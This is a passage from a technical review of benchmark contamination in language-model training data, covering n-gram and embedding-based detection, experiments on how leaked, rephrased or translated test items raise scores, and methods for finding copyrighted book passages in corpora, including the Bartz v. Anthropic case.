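Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a search over many rules could favour one that flags easy items, but think it unlikely that such a rule would do well across many benchmarks. They also note that, on about half of the benchmarks, larger models gained more from the same flagged items, as one would expect if they had memorised more. This is suggestive, but could also happen without memorisation. A small model that fails nearly every question in a benchmark will fail the easy ones too, so a gap between easy and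 hard items will appear only in models strong enough to solve some of them. Pythia's lack of gain on difficult math could likewise reflect either less memorisation or an inability to solve even the easier items.

A better control is a model of similar ability that was not trained on the matched text. If this model also does better on the flagged items, those items are easier. If it does equally well on flagged and unflagged items while the first model does not, exposure is the more likely cause of the first model's higher score on the flagged items. Such a model can be hard to find because developers train on many of the same web pages.

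*HRM-Text* still applies Llama 2's cut-offs of 20% and 80%, and reports that its one-billion-parameter model scored 81.1 on 5,904 items of DROP, a reading benchmark, that had no overlap with its training data. Exposure to copies long enough to match can't explain that score, but the score doesn't show whether overlap raised results on the other items. DROP is also one of the three benchmarks for which GPT-3's developers found passages in GPT-3's training data without the questions, so any advantage on the overlapping items could come from familiarity with the passage.

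Comparing scores on the clean items with scores on the full set is uninformative when a rule flags nearly everything or nearly nothing. On one reading benchmark, the rule used for GPT-3 left only 38 of 7,353 items unflagged. The model scored about ten points higher on those 38 than on the full set. Contamination should raise scores, so it can't explain why the full set's score was lower.

### What exposure does to a score

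Experiments that change the training data avoid the problem of easy items. In one such experiment, reported in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, researchers deleted the DCLM documents that matched test items and retrained three versions of the model, each on a different selection of documents. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks went from 62.39% to 62.17% in one version, from 58.26% to 58.77% in another and from 59.42% to 59.88% in the third. Training runs that differ only in their random starting point vary by about as much.

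This shows that ordinary contamination did not noticeably inflate those averages. It is weak evidence about individual items, because only 161 of the 36,934 items were flagged. Even if exposure had raised accuracy on those 161 by 20 points, the averages would barely have changed.

Planting test items in the training data shows the effect of contamination more clearly. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models (34 million to 344 million parameters) on corpora that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The models had to write out full solutions. With up to ten copies, they scored about the same as models trained without the test set, but at about 100 copies their scores jumped to the maximum. The advantage disappeared when the researchers changed the wording or the numbers of the problems.

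The figure of 100 copies should not become a general threshold. For the largest of these models, 100 copies of the test set made up about 2% of all training text, far more than any benchmark would occupy in a corpus of trillions of tokens. The larger models also benefited more from the same number of copies.

The form of the test probably matters too. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a model choosing between given answers only has to assign the right one a higher probability than a few wrong ones. To write out a memorised solution, it must get a long series of tokens right. Fewer copies may therefore be enough to raise a score on multiple-choice questions.

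Exposure to a test item can leave a trace in a model before it changes the model's score. In the MATH experiment, training on even one copy clearly raised the probability that the models assigned to the tokens of the test solutions. For most models, the increase was larger than the researchers estimated any amount of training on clean data could produce. So a method that looks for such traces may identify an item as seen even though the model still can't solve it.

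When test items appear in training can matter more than how many copies appear. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tests exposure during fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a finished model on selected examples. It compares a model tuned on 15,000 clean examples with one tuned on about 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. The first model averaged 42.47% on the benchmarks and the second averaged 53.27%. Three copies were enough to raise the average because test items made up more than a quarter of the fine-tuning data and came at the end of training. The score was 40% instead of 21.67% on one 2025 math contest, but it did not change on another contest.

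Bordt and colleagues showed that the effect of seeing multiple-choice questions early in training can fade. Schaeffer and colleagues observed a similar dilution with written solutions when they continued training on fresh text. They also found that contamination helped less when the model picked tokens partly at random instead of always taking the most probable one. Scores then fell by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated models, compared with about 2 for models that had seen ten copies or fewer. One wrong token can derail a recited solution, whereas a model that works out the answer may have several ways to reach it.

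A search can record much of what mattered in these experiments, including how many documents contain an item, whether the answer appears with it, and which stage of training used the data. If the developer keeps only a label of clean or dirty, a question quoted on one web page used early in training looks the same as a question that appeared three times, with its answer, in the fine-tuning data.

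## Leaked test items that n-gram matching misses

A model can learn the answer to a test item from a text that shares no long run of words with it. An n-gram search will not flag that text at any threshold, because it finds no matching n-grams. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) collected examples of such leaks, and later studies have added more.

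### Seven causes

N-gram matching misses test items that are shorter than the n-gram. The MMLU question "What type of meat is on a traditional Reuben sandwich?" has ten words without its answer options, so a search for shared 13-word sequences can't find even an exact copy. In a test of translating Egyptian hieroglyphs into German, the reference translations averaged about four to six words, and *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) reports that 32% of them matched the training data exactly. Comparing whole items as well as n-grams can find such copies, though very short items also match by coincidence.

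The corpus may contain an answer without its question, which a search for the question would miss. For example, MBPP asks for a Python function that computes the volume of a sphere. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found a one-line C function for the same calculation, without the question, in the training data of the open model Olmo 3. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) scores the two halves of each translation item separately and keeps the higher score. This catches answers without questions, but it also flags items when only the question is in the corpus.

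Reformatting that text cleaning doesn't undo can break up a match. If the cleaning routine deletes commas, "1,250,000" becomes one word, while "1 250 000" remains three.

N-gram matching can also miss a test item whose numbers and names have been changed. One GSM8K test question gives Emil's age and asks for the combined ages of his father and brother. A question in the benchmark's own training split uses the names Diane, Alex and Allison and different ages, but takes the same steps to solve. The longest run of words they share is "what is the sum of the ages of", which could appear in many other age problems. A search could replace every number and name with a placeholder before hashing, but then it would treat all questions from one template as the same question.

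A paraphrase can remove nearly every run of words it shares with the original, since changing every seventh word is enough to remove every shared 7-gram. Yang and colleagues rewrote a GSM8K problem about a woman who sells duck eggs. The two versions have the same numbers and answer but share at most four words in a row.

N-gram matching also misses test items that have been translated. MBPP includes a task to write a function that sorts a dictionary by value, and Olmo 3's training data contains the same task as a Chinese comment above a line of Python.

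Synthetic data, meaning text that a language model wrote for use in training, can contain any of these variations. Yang and colleagues found rephrased versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 tasks in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises that an OpenAI model generated. One of these tasks is to add up the numbers from 1 to n, an exercise so common that the overlap may be a coincidence. It's impossible to tell from the text alone whether the generating model had seen HumanEval.

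### Training on rephrased test items

Yang and colleagues tested whether paraphrases matter by having a language model rewrite the items of three benchmarks and training other models on the rewritten items.

| Benchmark | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

GPT-4, a far larger model, scored 67.0 on HumanEval at the time. A search for shared 10-grams found none of the rephrased items.

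The search was bound to fail, because the rewriting procedure rejected any version that an overlap check could still detect. The training was also extreme, since the models went through the rephrased MMLU test set 16 times. The experiment therefore shows that rephrased items can raise scores without triggering an n-gram filter, but not how often this happens or how large the effect is in ordinary training.

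Yang and colleagues also searched real training data. They found rephrased versions of 18.9% of HumanEval's tasks in a 4 GB sample of The Stack, a collection of source code, and 8.5% in a 16 GB sample of RedPajama, an open training corpus. The official training split of MATH contained rephrased versions of 79 test problems. In one pair, the training problem is to find how many three-digit numbers are divisible by 11, and the test problem is to find how many are multiples of 11.

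### The search of Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues could run a larger search for semantic duplicates because the developers of Olmo 3 publish its training data. They searched all the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, about 260 GB of text in total.

They used a model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. For each test item, they took 100 of the most similar texts from each of five datasets. A language model then judged whether each text duplicated the item, and a stronger model checked the pairs the first one accepted.

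They found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of the 468 CodeForces problems and for every MBPP task. They argue that these are lower bounds because they searched so little of the pretraining data and because the judge missed more duplicates than it falsely reported. On pairs they had labelled by hand, the first judge identified at least 96% of the exact and equivalent tasks. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem, and 16.5% of such MBPP pairs. It wrongly labelled at most 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates.

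That last error rate matters more than it seems, because one accepted text is enough to count an item as duplicated. At a 5% error rate, an item with no duplicates would still get about 25 false matches from 500 texts. False matches at that rate would not explain most of the MBPP result. When the judge saw only the closest text from each dataset, about 90% of the tasks had a duplicate, while a 5% error rate would produce only about 23%. The CodeForces result is less certain. The study confirmed 1,150 of up to 234,000 pairs, or about 0.5%. A 0.5% error rate could produce that many, and a hand check of a few dozen non-duplicates can't rule it out. The second judge should have removed many of the errors, but the published error rates are for the first.

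The definition of a duplicate is also broad, covering any training example that teaches a model enough to solve the test item. One MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a binary string. Its "duplicate" asks for the largest sum of any run of numbers in a list. A programmer would see that the same method solves both once each 0 counts as 1 and each 1 as −1, but recognizing this is most of the difficulty of the task.

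The two problems shared only an algorithm in 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of a sample of MBPP pairs. A narrower definition that accepted only restatements, paraphrases and translations would include about 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs.

### Why standard decontamination removed so few

Spiesberger and colleagues then applied several decontamination methods to the pairs they had confirmed. The table gives the share that each would have removed.

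| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3, 13-word match | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3, full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, full pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash with 13-gram matching | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Part of the explanation is that Olmo's developers had already removed copies with an n-gram filter, so the table can't show what share of all leaks these methods catch. Most of the remaining pairs also have different problem statements, which these methods weren't designed to match. The combined row includes a method for code that can ignore variable names, but on its own it removed only 0.21% of the MBPP pairs, so renamed variables are not the main reason for the misses.

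The search also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. The model's developers had run decontamination and published a ZebraLogic score. An ordinary n-gram search comparing the training data with ZebraLogic would have found the copies, so most likely nobody ran one. The developers have since corrected the error.

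Olmo 3's score on ZebraLogic rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during the stage that used this data, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are the likely cause. That is plausible but unproven, because the score also rose from 18% to 28.4% during the previous stage, and they found no copies in that stage's data.

### Do semantic duplicates raise scores?

Spiesberger and colleagues tested this mainly on MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that a model must solve by reasoning. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the mysteries and tested it on both halves. Accuracy on the other half, which had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data, rose from 66.0% to between 86% and 88%. Exact copies and rewritten mysteries raised accuracy equally well.

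They then tried a more realistic amount of contamination. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given MBPP task, so they included four rewritten versions of each of 125 mysteries in a set of 10,000 fine-tuning examples. After ten passes through this set, three models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the held-out mysteries than the same models fine-tuned on clean data.

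| Model | Clean data | With semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% |

For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The rate is "natural" only in a limited sense, because it comes from simple programming exercises. The search found no duplicates of MuSR and only about 2.5 confirmed pairs per CodeForces problem. Duplicating 125 mysteries at once also made murder mysteries 5% of the fine-tuning data.

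It is unclear whether the models benefited from duplicates or simply from practice. The held-out mysteries had no duplicates in the data, so the models must have become better at this type of puzzle. Separating the two explanations would require fine-tuning a model on new mysteries that don't match any test item. The study instead used the corpus texts most similar to MuSR, which didn't help, but none of those texts was a MuSR-like puzzle.

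Spiesberger and colleagues call the gains "shallow" because they didn't extend to a related benchmark of detective stories. This is weak evidence, because Olmo 3 scored 28% on that benchmark, where guessing would give about 24%. The benchmark may have been too hard to show any improvement. MBPP duplicates did raise the score on a related benchmark, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%. On ZebraLogic, rewritten puzzles barely helped, and one set lowered the score by more than eight points.

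### When a duplicate is legitimate practice

Training on semantic duplicates could be a good way to teach a model. MBPP consists of exercises for beginners, such as picking the even numbers out of a list. Programming courses commonly include that exercise, and students who do it aren't cheating. If an MBPP score is meant to measure whether a model can write routine code, practising routine code doesn't make the score misleading.

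The same practice is a problem if the score is supposed to show that a model can work out a method for a new problem, as contestants must in a programming competition. If a training example explains the key idea, the model can reuse the method instead of working it out. Whether a duplicate counts as contamination therefore depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure.

Spiesberger and colleagues accept that developers may reasonably try to cover every common task in training. But they argue that developers should then say so, and that covering known tasks may not be the same as handling new ones.

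Researchers also disagree about problems that differ only in their numbers. Yang and colleagues worry that models will memorise the solution pattern, but leave open whether this is contamination. *What Should We Remove?* (2026), a study of training problems with checkable answers, classes problems with changed numbers as legitimate. A developer can report exact copies, paraphrases, changed numbers and shared methods separately, rather than as a single percentage that hides this disagreement.

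### Embedding search and language-model judges

Embedding search can find paraphrases, but a similarity threshold is a poor way to decide which texts to delete. In the Olmo 3 search, 60% to 85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates. In *What Should We Remove?*, which also used a threshold of 0.8, at least 52 of 59 sampled deletions were mistakes. The two studies used different data and definitions, so a threshold that works for one search may fail badly in another.

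The right threshold also depends on the subject. Yang and colleagues found that 0.8 could work for MMLU's algebra questions but would miss many rephrased sociology questions, while 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) raised the threshold to 0.8 because security texts share so much vocabulary.

It is usually better to use embeddings only to find candidates and have a language model judge them. Yang and colleagues tested this on 200 pairs of MMLU questions. Half paired a question with its rephrasing, and half were random. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect method. The judge scored at least 0.94 on every subject, whereas one embedding method fell to 0.11 on rephrased history questions. But random pairs are easy to reject, and in a real search the judge is given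 only the closest matches.

Judges also make mistakes. In the Olmo 3 search, the judge marked the C function for the volume of a sphere as equivalent to the MBPP task, but C rounds 4/3 down to 1, so the function returns only three quarters of the correct volume.

Spiesberger and colleagues suggest filtering whole corpora with a small classifier, and they trained one for MBPP on the judge's labels. It found 89% of the duplicates in a test set and wrongly flagged 3 of 420 other pairs. Those error rates give high precision when a quarter of the pairs are duplicates, as in the test, but only about 5% when 4 in 10,000 are. Random documents should be easier to reject than the test pairs, but the calculation shows why a search needs to narrow down the candidates first.

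Computing the embeddings is the most demanding step. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) calls it prohibitive for large datasets. Embedding the 260 GB from Olmo 3 took about two days on eight H100 GPUs, so embedding all of the pretraining data would take roughly 200 days on the same machine, or 38,000 GPU-hours. That is too much for most outsiders but not for a large developer. For comparison, Idahl and colleagues used about 3.1 million GPU-hours, on an older type of GPU, to translate a corpus with language models.

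Developers can reduce the work by checking only the later stages of training, where the datasets are much smaller. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a pipeline for checking all the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data of two models. The pipeline looks for shared 8-word and 13-word n-grams and compares embeddings. It then sends the strongest candidates to Claude Opus 4.6 and deletes an example only if Claude rates the overlap as serious enough. Because the pipeline compares only the training prompts with the benchmark questions, it could miss a test answer that appears in a response to a different prompt.

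Testing a model on paraphrased questions can't reliably replace finding the leaked text in its training data. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) paraphrased the questions of WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark, and every model they tested did worse on the new versions. The largest Pythia model fell from 63% to 52%, although its training corpus, the Pile, contained none of the original questions in full. The Pile could still have contained reworded copies. But the paraphrasing also moved the blank to the end of each sentence and changed how the researchers scored the answers, which may explain the drop without any leak.

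### Translated test items

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training on Chinese translations of MMLU raised Llama 2 13B's score from 54.8 to 80.9. An embedding model made for English found almost none of the translated questions, but a multilingual one found nearly all.

In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four newer models on Arabic translations of test items and then tested the models in English. When the training data included all the translated items, English MMLU accuracy rose in every model, from 57.7% to 69.0% in Mistral 7B but only from 55.3% to 58.1% in Qwen3 1.7B. Two tests that look for signs of memorisation in a model's English responses mostly failed to detect the exposure. Results on a reading benchmark were mixed, perhaps because the test supplies the passage. The models trained on more translated items also had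 more training data overall, which could explain some of the gain.

Translation benchmarks have a further weakness, because they often contain the same sentences in many languages. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Bloomz, a model that was trained on the FLORES benchmark. Bloomz reproduced memorised Tamil translations even when the researchers reworded the source sentence or replaced it with a version translated back from another language. On other collections of text, it could hardly translate into Tamil. A search should therefore look for the sentences of each language separately, because a search for the original sentence pairs could miss the relevant exposure.

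Leaked English test items can affect many other benchmarks too. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks and found that 56% of their datasets, counting each language version separately, were translations from English. Of 23 recent model releases, only three reported any test for contamination, and none of those three examined leaks between languages.

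Developers now translate training data on a large scale, which can turn one leaked page into dozens that an English search won't find. Idahl and colleagues translated their English documents into 36 languages and released the translations without decontaminating them. They considered the risk low because deleting the English documents that their n-gram filter flagged had made no consistent difference to a small model's scores. But that model was trained on the English originals, so the experiment didn't test exposure through translation. It is also weak evidence about paraphrases, which the filter would have left in both versions of the data. The easiest precaution is to search the English documents before translating them, while an exact copy of a test item still has the same words.

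## Finding copyrighted passages in a training corpus

Winnowing is much better suited to finding books and articles than test items, because a pirated book can put tens of thousands of words into a corpus in their original order, while a leaked test item may be a single sentence on a web page. With n-grams of k = 4 words and windows of w = 6 hashes, a 90,000-word novel has about 25,700 fingerprints, while a 30-word test item has about eight. If damage to the text destroyed 99% of the novel's fingerprints, about 257 would still match.

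A long copied passage also keeps its fingerprints in the same order and the same distance apart. Any two long English texts share some stock phrases, but in unrelated places. If five phrases each occur once in two unrelated documents, the chance that they come in the same order in both is 1 in 120, and the chance that they are also the same distance apart is far smaller.

### What breaks up a copied passage

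The text in the corpus is rarely identical to the rightsholder's own file. The differences come from several steps:

- **Scanning.** Software that reads scanned pages misreads some letters, for example turning "modern" into "modem". One wrong word spoils four n-grams when k = 4 and seven when k = 7.
- **Hyphenation.** Printers split words at the ends of lines. After a scan, "beloved" may become two words, "be" and "loved".
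- **Splitting.** Developers cut long documents into chunks. If a novel becomes 50 chunks, each contains about 2% of it, so a rule that a document must contain 20% of the book's fingerprints would find nothing.
- **Boilerplate removal.** Page numbers and running heads interrupt a passage if they stay in the text. A filter that deletes them may also delete real lines that look similar, such as very short lines of dialogue.

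A small k reduces the number of matches lost to scanning errors and hyphenation. By the guarantee formula, two texts with nine consecutive words in common will share a fingerprint when k = 4 and w = 6, compared with 12 words under arXiv's settings. A small k also produces more coincidental matches, so a search with k = 4 needs another way to exclude them.

### How FindMyText builds chains

FindMyText, the open-source tool by Olsen and colleagues, uses the positions of the fingerprints for this. It works as follows:

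1. Split each corpus document into words, ignore punctuation, and winnow the text with k = 4 words and w = 6.
2. Build an inverted index, which lists every document and position where each fingerprint occurs, much as the index of a book lists page numbers. Positions count characters from the start of the document.
3. Winnow the query text in the same way and look up its fingerprints.
4. For each match, subtract the position in the query from the position in the document. The result is the offset.
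5. Link two matches if they are at most 30 characters apart in the query and their offsets differ by at most 10.
6. Discard every group of linked matches with fewer than five fingerprints. The document's score is the size of its largest remaining group, or chain.

The table shows a made-up example:

| Position in the query | Position in the document | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51,000 | 50,000 |
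| 1,022 | 51,022 | 50,000 |
| 1,047 | 51,048 | 50,001 |
| 1,060 | 12,300 | 11,240 |
| 1,071 | 51,072 | 50,001 |
| 1,090 | 51,091 | 50,001 |

Five of the matches have nearly the same offset and form a chain. The offset rises by one because the document has an extra space. The match at 1,060 is a stock phrase that also occurs elsewhere in the document, and its offset keeps it out of the chain.

The limit of 10 applies between linked matches, so small shifts can add up over a long chain without breaking it. A 40-character running head is too large a shift, and the tool starts a new chain after it. The tool can still detect the copying, because each page can form its own chain, but the score is a poor measure of how much of a book the corpus contains. A complete novel with a running head on every page may score no higher than a single page quoted in a review. To measure the extent of the copying,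 a user has to add up all the chains across all the chunks. The tool's web interface can help by highlighting every chain in the query.

One processor core can fingerprint a million characters, about two novels, in roughly 0.15 seconds. On a 64-core machine, a query took about 10 milliseconds over 381,000 Wikipedia articles and 450 milliseconds over 50.7 million web pages. Olsen and colleagues plan to release indexes of established training corpora such as Common Crawl, so that rightsholders would not have to build their own.

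### Testing chains against plain counts

Olsen and colleagues tested the tool on Wikipedia, arXiv papers and web pages from a collection called HPLT. For each corpus they generated 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative cases. They used the Smith-Waterman algorithm to decide which cases were positive. It finds the best-matching stretch of two texts by adding points for matching characters and subtracting points for substitutions and gaps, so it tolerates small errors. It is far too slow to search a corpus, but it can compare two documents.

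To make a positive case, they took a fragment of a corpus document and damaged it with the kinds of edits that corpus cleaning introduces. They stopped when its alignment score was just above 1,000, which corresponds to about half a page, and then joined the fragment to unrelated text. The fragment in their published example has about 170 words, with errors such as "fath-er" and a stray page number mid-sentence.

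The negative cases are decoys made from complete corpus documents. The researchers shuffled groups of sentences, had a language model paraphrase parts of the text and inserted boilerplate until the alignment score fell below 100. At that point, no shared passage was longer than one or two sentences.

The results are reported as AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A perfect method has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

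| Method | Wikipedia | arXiv papers | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | .066 | .569 | .581 |
| Embedding search | .000 | not tested | not tested |
| Number of shared fingerprints | .868 | .335 | .907 |
| Chains | .998 | .991 | .999 |

An AUC of .335 means that the decoy scored higher than the real copy about two times in three. This happened because the papers are long. A clean 170-word fragment shares about 47 fingerprints with its source. An 8,000-word paper has about 2,280, so a decoy made by shuffling its sentences needs to keep only a little over 2% of them to score higher, and shuffling leaves most of the four-word sequences inside each sentence intact. A decoy made from a 600-word Wikipedia article would have to keep more than a quarter of its fingerprints. Chains avoid the problem because the fingerprints that remain in a shuffled paper are scattered over many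 different offsets.

The other methods score low partly because the decoys are difficult. An embedding search rates a paraphrase of a whole article as more similar to that article than half a page of it buried in unrelated text, and the AUC of .000 means it did so every time. Counting fingerprints would probably do much better if the negative cases were ordinary unrelated documents.

Some of the decoys might also interest a rightsholder. A web page that reprints a novel's sentences in a different order, some of them paraphrased, is a negative case under this standard, but the novelist may well have a complaint about it. Flagging pages on a low fingerprint count can be useful here because it ignores order, which is also why it did badly in the test. Running both methods and reading the documents on which they disagree would take little effort.

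The advantage of using chains is large enough to be convincing, but all the test cases are synthetic. Olsen and colleagues also tuned the limits of 30 and 10 characters on cases made by the same procedure, so the tool may do less well on other kinds of damage. They excluded documents longer than 100,000 characters, or roughly 18,000 words, which leaves out most full-length books.

The shortest positive cases had an alignment score of 500, which corresponds to perhaps a quarter of a page. On arXiv papers, the AUC of chains fell only slightly at that length, from .991 to .982. But precision at 99% recall fell from .980 to .932, which means that flagged decoys rose from about 20 to about 72 out of 1,000. Nobody has tested passages between one or two sentences and a quarter of a page long, a range that includes many quotations and short excerpts.

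The precision figures also don't apply to the minimum chain of five, because Olsen and colleagues calculated them at whatever score gave 90% or 99% recall, and didn't publish those scores. A decoy may contain an intact sentence long enough to form a chain of five, so a user who accepts every chain as a finding should expect more false alarms than the table suggests.

### How long a copy has to be

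The figures below show how much text a chain needs, calculated from the published settings rather than measured. The released code may differ from the published description in ways that change these figures.

In the worst case, winnowing with w = 6 keeps one hash in six, so five common fingerprints require 30 shared hashes. Thirty consecutive four-word n-grams span 33 words, and a shared run of 32 words may yield only four fingerprints. On average, 23 shared words are enough for five.

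Even 33 copied words do not guarantee a chain, because neighbouring fingerprints can be too far apart for the 30-character limit on links. They can be up to six words apart, which is 33 characters at arXiv's average of 5.5 characters per word. A chain can therefore break in the middle of an exact copy.

Such breaks should happen often. With random hashes, every gap length from one to six words is equally likely. If only six-word gaps are too long, one gap in six breaks the chain. In the Pile, where words average about 6.5 characters with their spaces, five-word gaps are usually too long as well, so about one gap in three breaks it. A 33-word exact copy contains eight common fingerprints on average. If the gaps are independent, the chance that five of the eight form an unbroken chain is about 72% when one gap in six breaks it and 40% when one in three does. Half a page has many more chances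 to form a chain, so these breaks are compatible with the good test results.

A user can check this by pasting a 33-word sentence from an indexed document into the web interface, where they can change both limits and the minimum chain length. Raising the 30-character limit to 60 should repair nearly all the breaks in exact copies, though it would also link more coincidental matches.

A misread word has a similar effect. The nearest intact n-grams on either side of it start five words apart, which is already close to the limit, so most misread words will end a chain. The undamaged text between two errors then has to form a chain by itself.

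Books can still be matched despite scanning errors because they have so many undamaged stretches. If a scan gets 5% of words wrong at random, a 90,000-word novel contains about 4,500 errors. Each error has a 0.95³³, or 18%, chance of being followed by at least 33 correct words, which leaves around 830 clean stretches of that length or longer. Even with 20% of words wrong, about 11 such stretches would remain. A poem or a one-paragraph excerpt might have none.

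### Near-duplicate sequence search

Peng, Wang and Deng took a different approach in 2023, with an algorithm that searches a corpus directly for passages similar to a query. It applies the idea behind MinHash to overlapping sequences within each document instead of to the whole document. The passages it finds need not share a long exact run of text with the query. The researchers developed it to check text written by models. According to *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), they used it to show that a notable proportion of the sequences generated by GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models had near-duplicates in the models' training data.

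A search that compares sets of single words can find copies whose edits are too close together for fingerprints. If someone replaces every fourth word in a passage of 100 different words with a new one, the copy has no four-word sequence in common with the original, so FindMyText cannot find it. The two passages still share 75 of 125 different words, a similarity of 60%. However, a single-word search would also give a passage and a scrambled list of its words a similarity of 100%, so its results need a check on word order.

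Olsen and colleagues did not test near-duplicate sequence search, so their results don't show which method would find more damaged copies of books. Chains are probably enough to find a long book with scattered scanning errors, but a similarity search has a better chance of finding a short text that someone has deliberately reworded.

### What a confirmed match leaves open

Olsen and colleagues are too generous to the method when they describe text containment as closely aligned with "substantial similarity", a legal test for whether one work reproduces another's protected expression. A chain shows that two texts share words, but copyright may not protect those words. A novel may open with a verse from the Bible, and its copyright page is mostly boilerplate. It makes sense to remove such text, and any long quotations from other authors, before searching.

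A match with the author's own words may be only a quotation, because reviews, study guides and online bookshops reproduce passages, often the same famous ones. The position of the matches in the book helps to distinguish excerpts from a complete copy. Twenty chains from the first chapter suggest a free sample, while chains spread evenly over all the chapters suggest a complete copy. As on arXiv, both texts may also have taken the passage from a third source that nobody searched.

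The text also doesn't show whether the developer had a licence. In December 2025 the Norwegian government made an agreement that allows developers to train Norwegian language models on copyrighted newspapers and magazines. According to the National Library of Norway, it covers publications up to one year before the model's release, so an article too recent for one model may be covered for a later one. The National Library of Norway and Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) lists associations of authors and book publishers among those represented by Kopinor, a Norwegian licensing organisation. A matching Norwegian text could therefore be lawful in one developer's corpus but unlicensed in another's, and only the contract can settle which applies.

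A match does not identify which copy the developer used, because a bought e-book, a scan of a printed copy and a file from a pirate site may all contain the same words. If the corpus text repeats the misread words of a particular pirated scan, that scan is a likely source, because a separate scan of a bought copy should have different errors. But many corpus builders clean up such errors, and pirated files can be copied from e-books that have none.

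### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The source of the copies was decisive in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued the developer of the Claude models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate sites and also bought and scanned printed books, including some of the same titles. Anthropic kept all these files in a central library and, according to the order, copied selections from it into "data mixes" for training.

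A book's presence in the library was therefore not evidence that a particular model had trained on it. Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case* quotes the judge as observing that Anthropic kept copies even after deciding not to use them for training.

ArentFox Schiff's *Landmark Ruling on AI Copyright* reports that the judge, William Alsup, ruled that training language models on the books was fair use, which US copyright law permits without the owner's consent. He ruled that scanning purchased books to replace the printed copies was also fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in the central library was infringement. Under this ruling, even a perfect search of the training data would not have won the authors their case, because it could prove only that the books were used for training, which the judge considered lawful. They needed evidence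 about what Anthropic had downloaded. Other courts may judge training differently, since this was one trial court's decision and the parties settled before any appeal court had ruled on it.

Anthropic's class action settlement covers 482,460 works on a fixed list, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). To qualify, a book had to be in the versions of LibGen or PiLiMi, two pirate collections, that Anthropic had downloaded, and it needed an ISBN or Amazon product number and a timely US copyright registration. The parties could identify these books from catalogue data without searching the training corpus.

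Anthropic states in the settlement that no part of the two collections was in the training corpus of any model it released commercially. The court quotes this as the company's statement and does not present it as its own finding. If the statement is true, authors are receiving about $3,000 per book, before costs and fees, for copies that no commercial Claude model was trained on. The statement covers only the files in those two collections. The text of a listed book could still be in the training data if it came from a purchased copy or an ordinary web page, so a text match would not contradict the statement.

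News coverage can blur this distinction. The full headline of ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) describes the books as "used to train the Claude chatbot", which the settlement does not establish.

A book's absence from the list is equally poor evidence that Anthropic did not have it. The list leaves out books whose copyright was never registered, even if Anthropic downloaded them. The court noted that claims about unlisted works remain open for this reason.

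The court approved the $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, both sides consider it in effect, provided no late appeal goes ahead. In its mid-November *Important Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), the Authors Guild expected the first payments in the week of 23 November, at about 70% of what each claimant is due. In return, the claimants gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books but kept the right to sue over anything its models write.

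## Whether a match shows that a model memorised the text

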